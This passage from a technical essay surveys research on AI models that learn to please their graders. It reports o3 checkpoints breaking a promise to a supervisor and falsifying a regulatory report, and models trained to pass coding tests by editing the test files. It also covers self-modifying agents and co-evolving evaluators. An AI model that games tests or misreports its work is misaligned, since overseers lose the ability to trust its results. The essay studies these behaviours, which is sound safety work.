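where logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. If it only guessed what users wanted from what the grader wanted, the conflict in the documents would remove that reason.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases. Its main failure was on the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

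They then tested four checkpoints from a training run of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, Δ rose during training whenever one of the two authorities was the grader. It changed comparatively little in other conflicts, for example between users and European law. If later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better, Δ should have risen similarly in both kinds of conflict. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

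A further experiment used honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so it may already have assumed that the grader rewarded completion. The gap was also small early in training and large late in training in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

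Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points for one model, up from 33 before this training, and 15 points for the other, up from 2. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests these models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

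### From behaviour to an inner evaluator

These experiments show that beliefs about a grader can control what a model does, and that this control grew during one training run. They do not show a separate component that scores plans. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5 that comes closer to showing one. The model's internal activity differed between environments where cheating was easier and those where it was harder, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation therefore affected the model's choices, but it may have been just one of many influences.

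The model's estimate of the outer evaluator can also be wrong. OpenAI describes cases in which a model may correctly recognise an alignment test but mistakenly conclude that it rewards following every instruction. A reward-seeker with this belief would fail the test.

The method also doesn't distinguish a model whose final goal is the grader's approval from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, as in deceptive alignment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the assumptions behind reward-seeking also make related aims plausible, such as aiming at whatever keeps the model in use. All these models could behave identically during training. *Alignment by Socialization* notes that selection for staying in use continues after training, because customers tend to give the next job to the instance that completed the last one.

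The finding may not hold for other models. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is some evidence that training does not always produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably.

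Such differences may be due to how varied the training was. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a toy model to compare reward-seeking with habits that earn reward in a single environment. It hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that with enough diversity, reward-seeking can dominate even if it starts out very rare.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that reward-seeking starts out a millionth as strong as each local habit, that both recommend the rewarded action at every step, and that each reward strengthens both by 2%. After 1,000 steps in one environment, the local habit is still a million times stronger. If training instead splits the 1,000 steps evenly over ten environments, each habit grows for only 100 steps while reward-seeking grows for all 1,000, so reward-seeking ends up about 55 times stronger than any of them.

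This depends on the model carrying over what it learns about graders from one environment to the next. Any skill that transfers has the same advantage, and a commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic generalises well without being reward-seeking. Diverse environments therefore favour general patterns, and may strengthen useful reasoning skills as much as attention to the grader.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace such qualitative arguments with measurements. Its framework, *trait selection decomposition*, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, and the researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. A trait could be a behavior that many parts of a model produce together. The framework can therefore help explain why models increasingly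 act as if they had adopted the grader's standard, but it doesn't show that they contain an evaluator that someone could remove.

The hardest cases for a model that follows its grader are those with no grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that the approval the model was tracking is then undefined. The model must extend its estimate of approval to situations where it has never received a score, much as the research agent had to extend u1 to proofs that nobody could read.

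## Emotion-like subsystems and commitments

An agent can have a good estimate of what its grader or its designers want and still attend to the wrong thing. Suppose the research agent is halfway through a long proof when the disk that holds its logs starts to fill up. Its u1 may rank the possible outcomes correctly, but the agent won't consult u1 about the disk unless something interrupts it. In people and animals, emotions cause many of these interruptions. An *affective subsystem* is a component that causes them in an agent, whether or not the agent feels anything.

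### What emotions do

Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, described the mind as a processor that has many needs but can do only a few things at a time. In a calm environment, it can queue its goals. It works on one until it succeeds, gets a good enough result, uses up the time allowed or runs out of methods, then moves to the next. A queue fails when a need has a deadline, so the processor also needs a program that runs alongside the main one, detects urgent conditions and can interrupt the current work. Simon identified this interrupt mechanism with emotion.

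In his account, a bodily need such as hunger has a level that rises over time and a threshold at which it interrupts. The threshold has to leave enough time to act. If the research agent's disk fills in ten hours and takes two hours to clear, the alarm must go off by the eighth hour. A computing budget that lasts a month can stay in the queue much longer.

Interruptions usually help, but a signal that keeps firing can stop the agent from finishing its response to it. Interruptions become rarer with practice. In Simon's example, a novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road, while a skilled one can ride and talk at the same time.

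Emotions also affect memory, because they direct attention. A hungry rat searching a maze for food can also learn where it gets an electric shock, since the shock interrupts the search. Similarly, an alarm that made the research agent study its failures more closely than its successes would fill its log with details of failures. Any score the agent later trained on that log would reflect the same imbalance.

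*Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) gives a related account, in which emotions involve one motive disturbing the processes that other motives produce. In a later online post, Sloman stressed that emotional states are incidental. An agent with limited resources and many changing motives needs certain mechanisms to cope with an unpredictable world, and those mechanisms can also produce emotional states. Feeling those states requires further mechanisms for self-monitoring. If Sloman is right, an agent could behave as if alarmed even though no one, including the agent itself, had built a mechanism for alarm.

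In *Thinking*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) proposed many small components that he called Critics. Each one recognises a type of problem and switches on a way of thinking that may suit it, such as looking for an analogy when the problem seems familiar, which makes Critics different from the critics of reinforcement learning. People hardly notice most of these switches, but Minsky thought that a large cascade of them is what we call an emotional state.

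Minsky discusses Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who had lost parts of his frontal lobes. Elliot still seemed intelligent, but when asked to sort documents, he might spend the whole day reading one of them. He also showed no sadness, impatience or frustration. Damasio suggested that this lack of emotion contributed to his bad decisions. Minsky suggested the opposite, that the damage hit the Critics that used to set off the cascades, and Elliot lost his emotions because he could no longer make that kind of choice.

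Like the promise score, an affective subsystem can have a lot of authority or very little. If an interrupt only makes the agent reconsider its plans using u1, false alarms waste time and missed alarms leave problems unnoticed, but the agent still chooses by u1. Some of Minsky's higher-level Critics have much more authority because they edit the collection of Critics after a bad choice.

### An emotion that triggers self-modification

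Ando (2025), in *Emotion-Gradient Metacognitive RSI (Part I)*, proposes an agent in which an emotion-like signal drives self-modification. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) The agent tracks its confidence c, its prediction error e and the novelty n of what it encounters, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its basic inner reward is

f = exp(exp(1.2c − 0.8e + 0.6n)) − 1.

The agent's total reward is the sum of its inner drive f, some further bonuses and one tenth of the outside reward. At launch, confidence c is 0.5, error e is 1 and novelty n is 0, so f is about 1.3. With full confidence, no error and maximum novelty, f would be about 423, while an outside reward of 1 would add 0.1. If the outside reward represents the designers' goal, that goal has very little influence. The paper's convergence argument requires the weight on outside reward to stay below a limit so that outside reward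 cannot cancel the inner drive. This limit protects the added evaluator from the original objective, but designers would presumably want to protect the original objective from the added evaluator.

According to the paper's main theorem on self-modification, the agent changes itself exactly when the gradient of f is positive and the agent's internal state carries enough information about the feedback it receives. The proof relies partly on design rules that already make the agent check for these conditions, so the theorem mostly restates the design. The first condition also adds little, because the gradient of the formula above always points towards more confidence, less error and more novelty. Only the gradient's size varies, so the agent cannot use its sign to decide when to change.

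In a supporting lemma, Ando makes the stronger claim that each modification raises the agent's capability by at least some minimum amount. Ando derives this from a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much capability can change when the agent's internal state changes by a given amount. But this limit does not guarantee that the change is an improvement, so the lemma does not follow.

The agent also invents its own goals. It accepts a goal if it expects self-modification to make it better at that goal and if an outside filter does not rate the goal negatively. Ando argues that the number of accepted goals will grow without limit.

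The paper illustrates the trigger with a 150-step run of a small neural network. The information measure passed its threshold at about step 18, and self-modification stayed on after that. The run shows that the trigger can fire but does not test whether such an agent stays safe. Ando leaves it to a second part to provide formal safety certificates and a way to undo changes.

### How a means becomes an end

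Ando's agent values confidence and novelty from the start, but an agent can also come to value something for its own sake that it first pursued as a means. The psychologist Gordon Allport described this in people in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). A sailor may first go to sea to earn a living and still long for the sea years later, as a wealthy banker. Allport held that the longing had become a motive independent of the need it grew out of.

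*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) calls a similar process in AI *motivation drift*. In its account of human motivation, things that predict reward become rewarding themselves. This lets people learn to pursue money, but it also leads some to collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry.

A means can become an end, or only seem to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a promising idea usually gives the research agent a result worth 10 the next day. With γ = 0.9, having the idea is worth 9. The agent might store this 9 as an estimate of future reward, as a critic does. If ideas of this kind stop producing results, and the agent corrects a tenth of its error each time, the estimate falls to about 3.1 after ten failures and keeps falling. The agent goes on valuing these ideas for a while only because its estimate adjusts slowly, so they have not become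 an end.

The agent might instead store the 9 as a reward for having the idea, the confusion Marklund and colleagues warned about. Disappointments then no longer correct the 9, much as with Allport's sailor. As long as ideas keep producing results, the two agents may behave much the same.

An obvious remedy, which Herd and colleagues consider, is to hardwire the agent's goals and make it work out the whole chain from action to goal every time. This is *model-based* choice. The alternative, *model-free* choice, relies on stored estimates of what has worked before and needs far less computation. They doubt that it would be practical for an agent to predict a whole future world before each step of its reasoning. They suggest a hybrid agent that uses stored estimates to guide its thoughts but full predictions to choose its actions, especially changes to its own motivation.

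Another drawback of hardwiring is that an agent may reinterpret a fixed goal as it learns, as in the ontological crises that de Blanc described. Motivation drift can protect against this. Herd and colleagues borrow the example of a Christian who loses their faith but still believes in helping the poor. They think this belief survives because helping the poor has acquired a value of its own. An agent with a single hardwired goal lacks this protection. Herd and colleagues present this as a dilemma for designers and do not resolve it.

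### Whether an agent would keep its curiosity

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a sufficiently capable AI would probably not keep a drive that had served its purpose. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, distinguishes the emotion of curiosity from its function, which is to gather information that may turn out to be useful. An agent can perform the same function by estimating the *value of information*. Suppose looking into an odd reading takes the research agent an hour and has a 2% chance of saving 100 hours later. Looking gains an hour on average, so the agent looks. If the chance is 0.5%, looking loses half an hour on average, so the agent moves on.

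Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent can learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to lead to something useful, and investigate those without taking any delight in discovery. This applies even when nobody could have estimated the benefit in advance, as when someone digs up an odd patch of ground and finds treasure. An agent that already does this has no reason to add the delight. They compare adding it to taking a drug that makes you love opening car doors, which wouldn't make you better at buying groceries and might keep you opening the door instead of getting into the car.

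They make the same argument about boredom. An AI that wanted only to eat tasty cheesecake might use up a whole galaxy trying different kinds until further improvements became negligible, then eat the best kind forever. It would have explored as much as its goal required without needing to find repetition unpleasant.

If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies treats curiosity as a rough substitute for calculating the value of information. An AI that starts out curious but is not attached to its curiosity may therefore remove it once it can reason explicitly about which questions to pursue. People do get attached to means, so someone who has driven to the same shop a hundred times may miss the drive after moving away. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models may also come to value some means as ends, and they consider it likely but not certain that an AI would end up purely calculating.

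Whether a drive lasts probably depends most on how the agent judges a proposal to remove it. Suppose that removing curiosity would raise the research agent's expected u1 from 10 to 11 but cost it 3 units of curiosity reward. An agent that judges the proposal by u1 alone removes the drive, but one that adds the two scores keeps it, because keeping it scores 13 and removing it scores 11. The drive's value counts in this decision if the agent stores it as a reward. If the agent stores it as a correctable estimate, it stops counting once the agent predicts the results directly. The hybrid that Herd and colleagues suggest would therefore favour removal, because it uses full predictions for this kind of action.

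An agent that lacks the computing power to calculate the value of every possible line of thought has a good reason to keep curiosity as a quick rule of thumb. It then keeps the drive as a means to its other goals, and may replace it when more computing power becomes available. To do so, the agent must also be able to find the drive. If the drive is a by-product of many mechanisms, as emotional states are in Sloman's account, there may be no single part to remove.

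Both outcomes leave designers with an agent somewhat different from the one they tested, because it has either gained a goal or lost a drive that may have shaped its behaviour during the tests.

### A module that acts against the agent's goal

An agent may also have good reason, judged by u1, to install a module that it knows will sometimes act against u1. In an *ultimatum game* over 100 units, a proposer offers a responder some whole number of units. If the responder accepts, it gets the offer and the proposer keeps the rest. If it rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder that cares only about units accepts any offer above zero, so a proposer who knows this offers 1 and keeps 99.

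Now suppose the responder installs a resentment module that rejects every offer below 40, and the proposer can see it. An offer of 39 would leave the proposer with nothing, so it offers 40 and keeps 60. The module has raised the offer from 1 to 40 without rejecting anything. If the proposer cannot see the module, it may offer 20, perhaps because other responders have accepted that much. The module then rejects the offer, and the responder gets nothing instead of 20.

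| Responder | Gets from a proposer who can see inside it | Gets from a proposer who cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Without the module | 1 | 20 |
| With the module | 40 | 0 |

If a share p of proposers can see inside the responder, the module gains 39 units with them and loses 20 with the rest. It produces an average gain when 39p > 20(1 − p), or when p is above about 34%.

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down, provided the other side learns of it in time. Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions can bind people in this way. In one example, a thief considers stealing a $200 briefcase from an owner who would lose $300 in earnings by going to court. A self-interested owner would let the matter drop, but an owner with a reputation for getting angry and suing anyway is a worse target,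 and so may never need to sue. Frank also argued that outward signs of emotion must be hard to fake, because otherwise anyone could display anger and nobody would believe it.

Omohundro applied the idea to AI in *The Basic AI Drives*, where an agent changes its utility function to value revenge, even when taking revenge leaves it worse off, and reveals this to an opponent. Bostrom gave a more cooperative example, in which an agent adopts keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trade with it. An AI could make such a change visible by publishing its code, but others would still have to trust that the published code is the code it runs.

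Commitments can also conflict. The responder could do even better with a visible threshold of 99, since a proposer that cares only about units would still rather keep 1 than nothing. But the proposer could install a module of its own that never offers more than 10. If each side commits before seeing what the other has done, both get nothing.

### Why Theorem 16 does not forbid the module

Theorem 16 would correctly rule out the resentment module if offers were independent of it, because the module could then only lose units. Under u1, accepting any offer above zero is better than rejecting it, so a successor that rejects some offers looks worse than one that accepts them all. The proof's comparison assumes that both successors get the same replies from the world with the same probabilities.

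A proposer who can see inside the responder offers 40 to the successor with the module and 1 to the successor without it. This breaks the theorem's assumption of modification independence, so a realistic agent compares the two offers and installs the module. It still judges the future by u1, consistent with the goal-preservation argument. But the theorem's conclusion no longer holds, because the agent's later actions may be worse by u1 than those its first policy would have chosen in the same situation. For example, the module rejects an offer of 20 that the first policy would have accepted.

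At that moment, the agent would also score higher on u1 by switching the module off and taking the 20. If it can do so, and proposers know it can, the module does not deter them. The module therefore needs control over the agent's action that u1 cannot override.

Repeated games weaken this requirement. Suppose the agent would lose 39 units in every later game if it switched the module off. With γ = 0.9, those losses have a present value of 351 units, so the agent has good reason by u1 to leave the module on and forgo the 20 units.

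An updateless agent of the kind Demski and colleagues describe would reject low offers without an added module or any other change to its code, if it expected enough proposers to predict its behaviour.

### Surrogate goals

A commitment to resist threats works badly when the other side carries out the threat anyway. In *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats*, Tobias Baumann proposed a way to limit the damage. The agent adds a new goal that has no value under its original objective and makes others aware of it, so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will target the new goal instead.

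Suppose an extortionist threatens to destroy results worth 100 to the research agent unless it hands over computing time worth 20. The agent gives in 70% of the time, and otherwise the extortionist carries out the threat. The expected loss is

0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44.

Now the agent gives itself a surrogate goal: to prevent a specific green square from appearing on a specific screen. It treats the square as exactly as bad as losing the results, so the extortionist can get the computing time just as often by threatening to display the square. If the new threat is also slightly easier to carry out, the extortionist has a reason to prefer it. The agent still hands over 20 units 70% of the time, but in the other cases it sees a green square instead of losing the results. Its expected loss, measured by u1, falls to 14.

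For this to work, the agent has to care about preventing the green square about as much as it cares about the results. Judged by u1, handing over computing time to prevent the square is a waste, just as rejecting an offer of 20 is. But if the agent ignored threats to display the square, the extortionist would go back to threatening the results. If it cared about the square more than the results, it would give in more often and attract more threats. The surrogate also must not change the agent's behavior when nobody is making threats, since an agent that spent its time guarding the screen would produce fewer results.

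Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied a more general form of the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). In their setting, each party sends a representative to play a game for it, and the parties can change the representatives' instructions beforehand. A change is a *safe Pareto improvement* if it is certain to leave every party at least as well off as before, even though nobody knows how the representatives will play. For example, suppose two companies send AI negotiators, and each company loses 10 if both negotiators refuse to yield. The companies could agree to reduce each one's loss from such a deadlock to 1, but instruct the negotiators to act as if it were still 10. If the negotiators deadlock 10% of the time, each company saves 0.9 on average, and neither is ever worse off.

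This guarantee depends on the assumption that the representatives will play the new game just as they would have played the old one. For a surrogate goal, the same assumption must hold after the agent modifies itself. A successor that judged by u1 and had no record of why the green square mattered might mistake the surrogate for an error and delete it, exposing the results to threats again.

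## Experiments with agents that build their own graders

A successor that deletes its surrogate goal is still hypothetical, but researchers already run agents that rewrite their own code for dozens of generations, and some of these agents have written evaluators for themselves. Today's systems rely on tests instead of the proof that the Gödel machine needed. They make many altered copies of an agent, score each copy on a set of tasks, and mostly build on the copies that score well.

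### What a hyperagent can change

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put two agents into one program. A *task agent* does the work, such as deciding whether a conference should accept a paper. A *meta agent* rewrites the program, including its own code. Its first instruction was simply to modify any part of the codebase. Every version that runs goes into an archive, from which a selection rule picks the parents of later versions, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring.

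The agents could edit their prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow, and could change how often they called the underlying language model. They could not edit that model, the tasks, the number of iterations or the program that scored them. Except in one side experiment, they could not edit the selection rule either. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed partly to stop agents from gaming their evaluation. An agent could therefore add evaluators to give itself feedback or guide its search, but these could not change the scores from the fixed program.

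### Evaluators that nobody asked for

Without being told to, one agent wrote a performance tracker that recorded every generation's score and calculated a trend by subtracting the average of the previous five scores from the average of the last five. If the last five averaged 0.61 and the previous five 0.57, the trend would be +0.04, suggesting that recent changes were helping. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such tools emerge from the pursuit of better task performance.

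The tracker only summarised the fixed scorer's results, but another addition applied its own standard. It raised an alarm when a paper reviewer gave almost every paper the same verdict. In one case, the reviewer accepted 99% of papers, and its accuracy was 49%. After the alarm, the meta agent corrected the reviewer, and accuracy rose to 63%. This standard worked because conferences had accepted about half of the papers in the set. If nearly all the papers had been bad, a reviewer that correctly rejected them would also have set off the alarm.

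An added standard can also conflict with the fixed score. In its notes from one run, the agent wrote that generation 55 had the best accuracy, 63%, but was "too harsh" because it accepted only a quarter of the papers. It described generation 64, with 61%, as the best balanced. The next changes made the criteria too lenient, and generation 66 accepted 94% of papers with an accuracy of 52%. The agent made its criteria stricter again after noticing the drop in the fixed score, which was its only check besides its own idea of balance.

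### Paper review and reward design

On test papers not used in the search, the best agents reached a median accuracy of 71% over five runs, compared with 63% for a human-written reviewer. The starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. When the researchers kept the original meta agent for the whole run, the median stayed at zero. An older self-improving system that people had adapted to the task reached 59%, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' result.

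In the second task, the agents built evaluators directly by writing reward functions. A simulated four-legged robot trained on each function, and a fixed program then measured the robot's performance. The robot had to walk forward during the search and raise its torso as high as possible in the final test.

A reward for torso height, the quantity the test measured, scored 0.348 because the robot learned to stand tall and stay there. The hyperagents' rewards scored a median of 0.372 and usually made the robot jump, which requires lowering the torso first. The reward that copied the objective therefore did worse, as one would expect from Singh, Lewis and Barto's argument about limited learners. The fixed program measured the robot's height rather than the reward it had collected, so the agents could not raise their scores by writing a reward that the robot could collect without gaining height.

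### Transfer to mathematics grading

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the agents had become better at improving agents in general. They took hyperagents from the earlier runs, froze the meta agents, and gave each one 50 iterations to produce a grader for solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The score was the share of solutions that the grader marked the same way as human experts.

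| What the researchers transferred | Median gain in 50 iterations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The task agent only | 0.100 |
| The meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent, which is good evidence that skill at building evaluators can carry over to a new subject. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the graders again started from zero due to their output format, and a grader written by people scored 0.670 on the same test. With 200 iterations and an editable meta agent, transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and new ones 0.610, which was not a significant difference, so the transfer may mainly have saved time.

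The system also improved the human-written grader, raising its agreement with experts on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. One edit gave the grader an expected distribution of marks, with full marks for about 35% of solutions. This can help on a fixed set of solutions, but if such a grader were used to guide an improving prover, the expected share would soon be too low, and the grader might mark down correct proofs to match it.

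In the side experiment, the agents could also rewrite the rule that chose parents, which gave them some control over which self-modifications were passed on. Starting from random choice, they wrote rules that balanced high scores against exploration. Their average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule, but these differences were not significant.

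### Replacing an evaluator in epochs

A fixed scorer needs a benchmark, and no program can test whether a newly written paper is good. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluator itself change during the search. Their system, named after a hypothesis that species must keep adapting to each other, divides the search into epochs:

1. The system freezes one evaluator, such as a paper reviewer. This reviewer grades everything the paper-writing agents produce until the epoch ends.
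2. Meanwhile, the meta agent produces other reviewers. These challengers judge an anchor set of papers for which the conferences' real decisions are known.
3. At the end of the epoch, the reviewer with the best anchor score takes over. If there is a tie, the present one stays.
4. The system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. It keeps the papers, and the new reviewer grades them again when the search returns to them.

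The system compares reviewers using a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the 5th percentile of the plausible values, to allow for luck. A challenger that judged 9 of 10 papers correctly gets about 0.64, and one that judged 85 of 100 correctly gets about 0.78, so the second wins.

Erasure prevents the search from mixing two standards. Otherwise, a writer whose papers had passed a lenient reviewer would keep its advantage over a writer who faced a strict one. When Iacob and colleagues ran the system without erasure, the ranking of agents barely changed after a new reviewer took over, and replacements eventually stopped.

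A lenient reviewer cannot pick its own successor, because the anchor controls replacements and the current reviewer has authority only over the writers.

### What the anchor guarantees

Let Q be the share of anchor items that an evaluator judges correctly. If the system's estimate of Q is off by at most η for every candidate, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

The factor of 2 arises for the same reason as in the bound for a slightly wrong utility function. For example, with η = 0.01, the present evaluator might have a true score of 0.800 but an estimate of 0.790, while a challenger has a true score of 0.781 but an estimate of 0.791. The challenger then replaces the present evaluator, and Q falls by 0.019.

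Such losses can add up. Five replacements at η = 0.01 allow a total loss of 0.10, enough to take an evaluator from 0.80 to 0.70 without breaking the guarantee at any step. One of the reported runs had 11 replacements, which would allow a loss of up to 0.22 at the same η, but the evaluator's anchor score rose from 0.03 to 0.48. If the system measures every candidate exactly on the whole anchor, η is zero and each replacement must raise Q, so an anchor of 100 equally weighted items allows at most 100 replacements.

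An η of 0.01 may be optimistic, because the cautious estimate is deliberately low. For an evaluator that judged 80 of 100 items correctly, the estimate is about 0.73 rather than 0.80. This has little effect on comparisons between candidates that have judged the same number of items, since their estimates drop by similar amounts, but it can distort comparisons between candidates that have judged very different numbers of items.

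Reusing one anchor causes a different problem. Suppose 50 challengers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. On an anchor of 100 items, the luckiest will typically score about 88%. It takes over, and the next challenger needs to be better or luckier on the same 100 items. Q can rise repeatedly while accuracy on new cases stays at 80%. The inequality still holds because it concerns only the anchor.

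Wang, Dorchen and Jin's validation gate allows the same examples to be used repeatedly, but it requires a cap on how flexible the models can become. The Red Queen system sets no such cap on its evaluators' code, but it keeps a separate test set that the search never uses, so the researchers can check afterwards whether an evaluator's accuracy was real. Iacob and colleagues say that even a good anchor confines evaluators to its own standard, and that a biased one lets them drift.

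### The coding result

The most prominent result comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. The agents' code already had to pass executable tests, and the Red Queen system added an evolving code reviewer as a second source of guidance. Its best coding agent passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for the best agent from a similar search with fixed evaluation, a difference of only two tasks. On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the scores were 119 and 116 out of 166.

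It is also doubtful that the reviewer's judgement produced the gain. The best coding agent appeared after the third of the 11 replacements. Every reviewer before the last one accepted nearly all code, including at least 82% of the code that failed the tests, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that this gave the search almost no signal. A more likely explanation is that attempts to build a better reviewer improved the coder directly, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts that both the coder and the reviewer used.

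The last reviewer was much stricter. On 337 pieces of code that earlier reviewers had also judged, it accepted 19% of those that failed the tests, down from 85%, but also only 47% of those that passed, down from 89%. Its anchor score was more than twice that of most of its predecessors, yet its accuracy, averaged over passing and failing code, was only 64%. One reason the improvement on the anchor carried over only in part may be that the anchor contained code by other models.

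### Reviewers and machine-written papers

Language models acting as judges tend to favour their own writing. Iacob and colleagues cite earlier findings that this *self-preference* is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own text, and that it persists even when the model's own answer is worse. They compared four reviewers on 100 human-written papers, half of which had been accepted at conferences, and on papers by AI writers.

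| Reviewer | Accuracy on human papers | Human papers accepted | Baseline writer's papers accepted | Best Red Queen writer's papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana, a prompt written by people | 63% | 13% | 1% | 5% |
| Published hyperagent | 73% | 25% | 12% | 40% |
| Baseline, from a search with fixed evaluation | 88% | 45% | 64% | 86% |
| Red Queen, after an adversarial test | 80% | 32% | 10% | 31% |

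The baseline reviewer was the most accurate on human-written papers, but it accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human-written ones. Its accuracy score could not show this because all the labelled papers were written by people.

The Red Queen system corrected the problem with an adversarial test. When a new reviewer took over, the system added the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted to a pool. Half of each later challenger's score came from its accuracy on human papers that conferences had accepted, a quarter from its accuracy on human papers that they had rejected, and a quarter from the share of the pool that it rejected. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 31% of papers by the best Red Queen writer.

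This lowered accuracy to 80%, compared with 88% for the baseline. In at least 18 of its 20 errors, the new reviewer rejected a paper that a conference had accepted. The pool also weakens the guarantee, because it changes at every replacement and the scoring standard changes with it. The pool counts for a quarter of the score, so replacing one pool with another can shift an evaluator's score by up to 0.25, on top of the loss of 2η.

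The test also assumes that every paper in the pool was a mistake. A reviewer could earn the full quarter by learning to recognise machine-written text and rejecting all of it, however good it was. Similar acceptance rates show fair treatment only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and no human experts read the AI-written ones. The lack of human review also affects the claim that the Red Queen writers improved. The four reviewers in the table accepted these writers' papers about 1.8 times as often as the baseline writer's, but those reviewers disagree widely.

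The experiment on mathematical proofs hints at a risk of developing an agent and its evaluator together. Three graders marked the best Red Queen prover's proofs of 20 problems. The grader that had evolved alongside the prover gave full marks to 12 proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 8 and 9. For a prover designed by people, all three graders gave full marks to 11. With only 20 problems, the difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the prover had adapted to its own grader's weaknesses.

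### Graders with weaker anchors or none

The idea of training a model on its own judgements predates these systems. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models, in which a model judges answers and then trains on the resulting preferences in the next round. A successor, meta-rewarding, also trains the model on preferences between judgements to make it a better judge. When the same model writes and judges the answers, a mistaken preference can pass from one round to the next with no outside check.

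More recent systems keep the model's weights fixed and change its instructions. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) has a solver, which does the tasks, and a grader, which scores the results and writes critiques. An update agent revises the grader in odd rounds, after inspecting the solver's work and the grader's reports, and revises the solver in even rounds. Changing only one at a time makes it easier to tell which change had an effect. Each revision may contain only a limited number of edits, and the limit shrinks over time.

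DUET's updates use no reference answers. A set of labelled examples determines only when to stop and which versions of the solver and grader to keep. This is a weaker anchor than the Red Queen system's, because a bad grader can guide several rounds of changes before it is discarded. Still, both the solver and the grader improved on all four benchmarks, and the solvers beat those from two existing methods that had access to the benchmarks' own evaluators. A variant that ignored the labels and stopped after a fixed number of rounds did about as well. This is encouraging for task performance, but the benchmarks had reliable answers that let the researchers confirm the improvement afterwards.

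In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the labelled anchor. Their evaluator inspects the agent's work as well as reading the agent's report of it. For a budget spreadsheet, it opens the file, reads the cells and recalculates the totals. A new version replaces this evaluator only if both inspect the same finished work and a reviewer with fixed instructions prefers the new version's findings. The reviewer compares the two sets of findings in both orders, and the new version must win both times. A changed version of the agent that does the tasks is accepted only if its own new output wins, so it gets no credit when a better evaluator picks out an older success.

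The researchers tested the method on office workflows (AutomationBench) and on customer service at a bank (τ³ Banking). The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Method | AutomationBench | τ³ Banking |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by a fixed evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% |
| Red Queen system, adapted to work without labels | 33.7% | 41.2% |
| Verify by Doing with a fixed evaluator | 35.4% | 47.1% |
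| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% |
| Search guided by the benchmark's own scores | 42.6% | 56.4% |

Letting the evaluator change added 1.6 and 2.4 points, about as much as results varied between runs. A fixed evaluator that inspected the work already provided most of the advantage over a single attempt. Access to the true scores added a further 5.6 and 6.9 points, though that search used a different method.

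Lin and colleagues also limit the damage a bad evaluator can do by resetting both the agent and its evaluator after every task. Mistakes therefore cannot build up over months of work, as they could in a research agent that kept its promise score. Within a task, the fixed reviewer and the wording of the request take the place of an anchor. If that reviewer prefers findings that only look well supported, the system has no labelled cases to reveal the error.

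### Higher scores and safer agents

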